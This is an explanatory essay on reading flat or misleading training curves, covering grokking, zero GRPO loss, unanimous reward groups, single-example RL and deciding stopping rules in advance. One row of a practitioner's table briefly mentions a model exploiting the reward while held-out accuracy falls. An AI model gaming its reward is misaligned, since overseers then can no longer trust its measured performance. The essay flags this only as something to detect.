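Even researchers who distrust rising curves may trust flat ones and give up on a method that would have worked. A network can change a lot while its test curve stays flat, and in GRPO a loss of zero is normal. But it is also easy to excuse a method that doesn't work by saying the model may learn later.

### Perfect in training, near chance on the test

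In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables for operations such as division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Each network saw half of its table in training and had to work out the other half.

Power and colleagues describe a run in which training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. They call this late improvement grokking. Before test accuracy caught up, the test loss rose for a long time and then fell. The rise looked like textbook overfitting, and most people would have stopped the run.

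The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. For another operation, when the training set contained 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make generalization take five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, the training and test curves stayed closer together. Power and colleagues also left weight decay out of the division run to emphasize how late generalization can start. In other experiments, weight decay was the most effective way to help the networks generalize.

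Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced similar delays on images, language and molecules, and removed the delay from arithmetic tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that they did both by controlling the size of the network's initial parameters. Since they had to induce the delays outside arithmetic, their result shows that such delays can happen there but not that they are common.

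Some networks never generalized. On *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, they memorized the training examples but still failed the test after 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. After the same number of steps, the division run had shown hardly any more sign of generalizing.

### What changed during the plateau

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network does its task. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs, and found that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For inputs *a* and *b*, its score for a possible answer *c* is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

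cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each term is 1 when *c* is the right answer. One term isn't enough, because with *k* = 14 an answer that is wrong by 8 still gets 0.998. If all five terms have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong one only about 1.4.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's output one at a time, and the loss rose sharply each time. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%.

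They then used the five frequencies to build two measures. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output, so it falls as the network learns the angle method. Excluded loss removes them and tests the network on its training examples. Memorized answers should mostly survive this removal, so excluded loss rises when the network starts to rely on the angle method instead. They computed both at checkpoints from the whole run (an epoch is one pass through the training data):

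| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The two standard curves stayed flat for 8,000 epochs while the network was learning the method it later used. Test loss dropped only when weight decay removed the memorized solution.

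This is strong evidence that a plateau can hide progress, but the measures would not have helped anyone decide whether to continue that run. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find the five frequencies, so at epoch 5,000 nobody would have known which ones to keep. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also say that their measures are specific to this task and can't predict when the drop will come.

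The sum of the squared weights, which researchers can measure without knowing the method, fell smoothly during the plateau. But weight decay pushes weights down in any run, so this sum would probably also fall in a network that never generalizes.

### Why the loss in GRPO can be zero

In GRPO, the reported loss can stay at zero through a whole run that is going well. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used program, describes a default of one update per batch of fresh answers and no KL penalty. Treating each answer as a single unit, the loss for a group of *G* answers is then

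*L* = −(1/*G*) Σ *Aᵢρᵢ*,

where *Aᵢ* is the answer's advantage and *ρᵢ* is its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The model hasn't changed since then, so every *ρᵢ* is 1. The advantages measure distance from the group's average, so they add up to zero, and so does the loss. The gradient depends on how each *ρᵢ* would change if the parameters moved, and these changes need not cancel.

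For example, suppose a model has a single parameter *θ* and answers correctly with probability *p* = σ(*θ*) = 0.25. Raising *θ* slightly increases the log-probability of a right answer at a rate of 0.75 and lowers that of a wrong answer at a rate of 0.25. The table compares a group with one right answer to a group with none. "Push" is the advantage multiplied by this rate:

| Answer | Mixed group: reward | Advantage | Push on *θ* | All-wrong group: reward | Advantage | Push on *θ* |
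|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.58 | +0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 | +0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 | +0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0 | +0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average advantage is zero both in a group with right and wrong answers and in a group with only wrong answers, so the loss is zero for both. Training on the mixed group still makes right answers more likely, but the model learns nothing from the all-wrong group.

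Some versions of GRPO give longer answers more weight, so their loss can differ from zero. If the right answer in the mixed group had 100 tokens and the wrong ones had 200 each, the loss would be about +0.25. With the lengths swapped, it would be about −0.35. The sign of the loss depends only on which answers were longer, and the update favours the right answer in both cases.

*Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a forum thread, describes a run whose logged loss was 0.0 while the size of the gradient stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12. The final loss, about 0.00002, matched the KL penalty alone. The gradients show that the parameters were moving, which the person who explained this took as proof that the model was being trained, but parameters also move when the rewards are random.

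### Zero reward on 70% of steps

A better signal is the share of unanimous groups, in which every answer gets the same reward. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of *G* answers is unanimous with probability

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*.

If each answer has probability *p* of being right, the chance that a group of eight is unanimous, meaning all right or all wrong, is under 1% when *p* is 0.5 but 66% when *p* is 0.05 or 0.95. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the usual loss and accuracy curves look stable when groups are unanimous. Hugging Face's program logs the share of unanimous groups. Verma recommends splitting that share into all-right and all-wrong groups, because all-right groups suggest that the problems are too easy and all-wrong groups suggest that they are too hard. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage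 Estimator* (2026), a study of models trained to operate phone apps, most groups had little variation by the end of training, mainly because nearly every attempt succeeded.

Verma nearly stopped a good run by misreading these signals. A model with 32 billion parameters was training on hard competition problems, with eight attempts at each. On about 70% of steps, both the reward and the loss were exactly zero. Verma had drafted the order to kill the run before checking the other steps, where the average reward was 0.48. (The loss was also nonzero on those steps, so the set-up must have differed from the simple case above.)

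If every problem had been equally hard, a run with no successes on 70% of its steps would have averaged at most about 0.15 on the others, not 0.48. The model evidently solved some problems about half the time and others almost never, so the zeros came from problems it couldn't yet do. The 0.48 average shows that the mixed steps provided a useful signal, but it doesn't show improvement over time. The only evidence of improvement is Verma's account that the model was learning steadily.

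An earlier run had looked similar, but in that one the model really wasn't learning. The reward stayed at 0.000 for all 156 steps. Every attempt in every group failed, so training had no successes to reinforce.

#### How far the curves lag

Verma also estimates that reward and loss curves trail a model's real ability by 50 to 100 steps, and advises against stopping a run that has been flat for less time than that. Verma says the figure comes from these particular runs and that others should measure their own by shifting the reward curve against the held-out accuracy curve until the two correlate best. This measures the delay between two curves, not between a curve and the model's ability, and two curves that both rise steadily will correlate well at almost any shift. The estimate supports some patience with a flat run, but the number of steps is unreliable.

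Verma combines three signals to decide what to do:

| Reward | Unanimous groups | Held-out accuracy | Likely meaning | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Few or some | Hasn't moved yet | Possible lag | Continue |
| Flat | Many | Flat | No signal to learn from | Change the data, reward or grouping |
| Flat | Many | Improving | Learning from the mixed groups | Continue, and look at those groups |
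| Rising | Any | Falling | The model is exploiting the reward | Stop and check the reward |

These are one practitioner's rules of thumb, and nobody has tested how often they lead to the right decision. The first row is the weakest because a flat reward curve with plenty of mixed groups fits a run with nothing to learn as well as one that is about to improve. A coin-flip reward, for example, would produce the same pattern.

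*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several ways to deal with unanimous groups, such as replacing them with new problems. This avoids wasted steps, but if a program discards all-wrong groups before computing the average reward, the curve will no longer show how often the model fails every attempt at a problem.

### Training on a single problem

Training accuracy can also reach its ceiling while a model is still improving. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail. The model could already do everything but the last step, a cube root. Accuracy on the problem levelled off near 100% before step 100, but accuracy on MATH-500 went on rising:

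| Step | 0 | 20 | 60 | 500 | 1,300 | 1,860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 accuracy | 36.0% | 53.8% | 69.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 74.0% |

Averaged over six tests, the model gained 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. When trained on a different problem, it gained 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. By the end of training, its answers to the sail problem mixed correct working with nonsense in several languages, but its test answers were still normal.

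GRPO would have had no signal left if every answer had been right. Wang and colleagues explain that the model still made occasional mistakes because the training also rewarded varied output. In a group of eight with one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and each right one +0.38, so even rare mistakes have a strong effect. Each step used 1,024 answers, so about five would still be wrong at 99.5% accuracy. Without the reward for varied output, the model improved little after step 150, which supports this explanation.

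The late gain resembles grokking, but the cause seems different. Removing weight decay made almost no difference here, whereas Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized without it or some other form of regularization. The test curve also rose early and then kept rising slowly, with no long plateau.

Most of the total improvement had little to do with the sail problem. Rewarding any answer the program could read, right or wrong, raised MATH-500 accuracy to about 65%. A 7B model from the same family could also complete many MATH-500 problems from memory. The late gains are smaller and less certain than the headline figures, especially if Wang and colleagues picked the final checkpoints for their high scores. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen maths problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, so the effect may not be limited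 to maths tests.

The mismatch reversed when Wang and colleagues trained on 1,209 problems instead. Test scores stopped improving significantly after about 1,000 steps, but training accuracy still hadn't levelled off after 2,000.

### Setting a deadline in advance

A flat curve can't prove that a model will never learn, because the model might still improve after another thousand steps. Researchers can use this possibility to defend any failed method indefinitely, and they are more tempted to do so the more compute they have already spent. They can avoid this by deciding before the run what would count as failure and when to check for it.

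How long to wait depends on when successful runs usually start to improve. Suppose that 30% of runs work, and that 80% of those have begun to improve by step 500. A run that is still flat at that point has a chance of 0.06/(0.06 + 0.70), or about 8%, of working. If 95% of successful runs have begun to improve by step 1,000, a run that is still flat then has a chance of about 2%. A team with records of earlier runs can estimate these figures. For a completely new kind of task, nobody can estimate them, so the team has to base its deadline on what it is willing to spend.

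After the dead run, Verma adopted the rule of stopping and changing the task if the first *N* steps produce no rewards and no mixed groups. *N* needn't be large. If 30% of steps in a run worth continuing would have some successes, as in the 32-billion-parameter run, and steps are independent, the chance of seeing none in ten steps is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If only 5% of steps would have any, it takes 59 steps to bring that chance below 5%. The 156 steps Verma ran were more than either case requires.

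A rule can allow exceptions, but the researcher should name them in advance too, because someone who looks through enough internal measures after a run has stalled will probably find one that is changing. For held-out accuracy, the researcher should also specify how large a rise counts, since a small one may be within the variation between seeds.

Changing the set-up so that a working method would show results sooner often takes less compute than running the original experiment for longer. In Power and colleagues' experiments, models trained on more data showed results sooner. Verma switched to an easier task that the model could sometimes solve, and the reward began to rise with the rest of the training set-up unchanged. The method had already been working, but the original task gave the model nothing to learn from.
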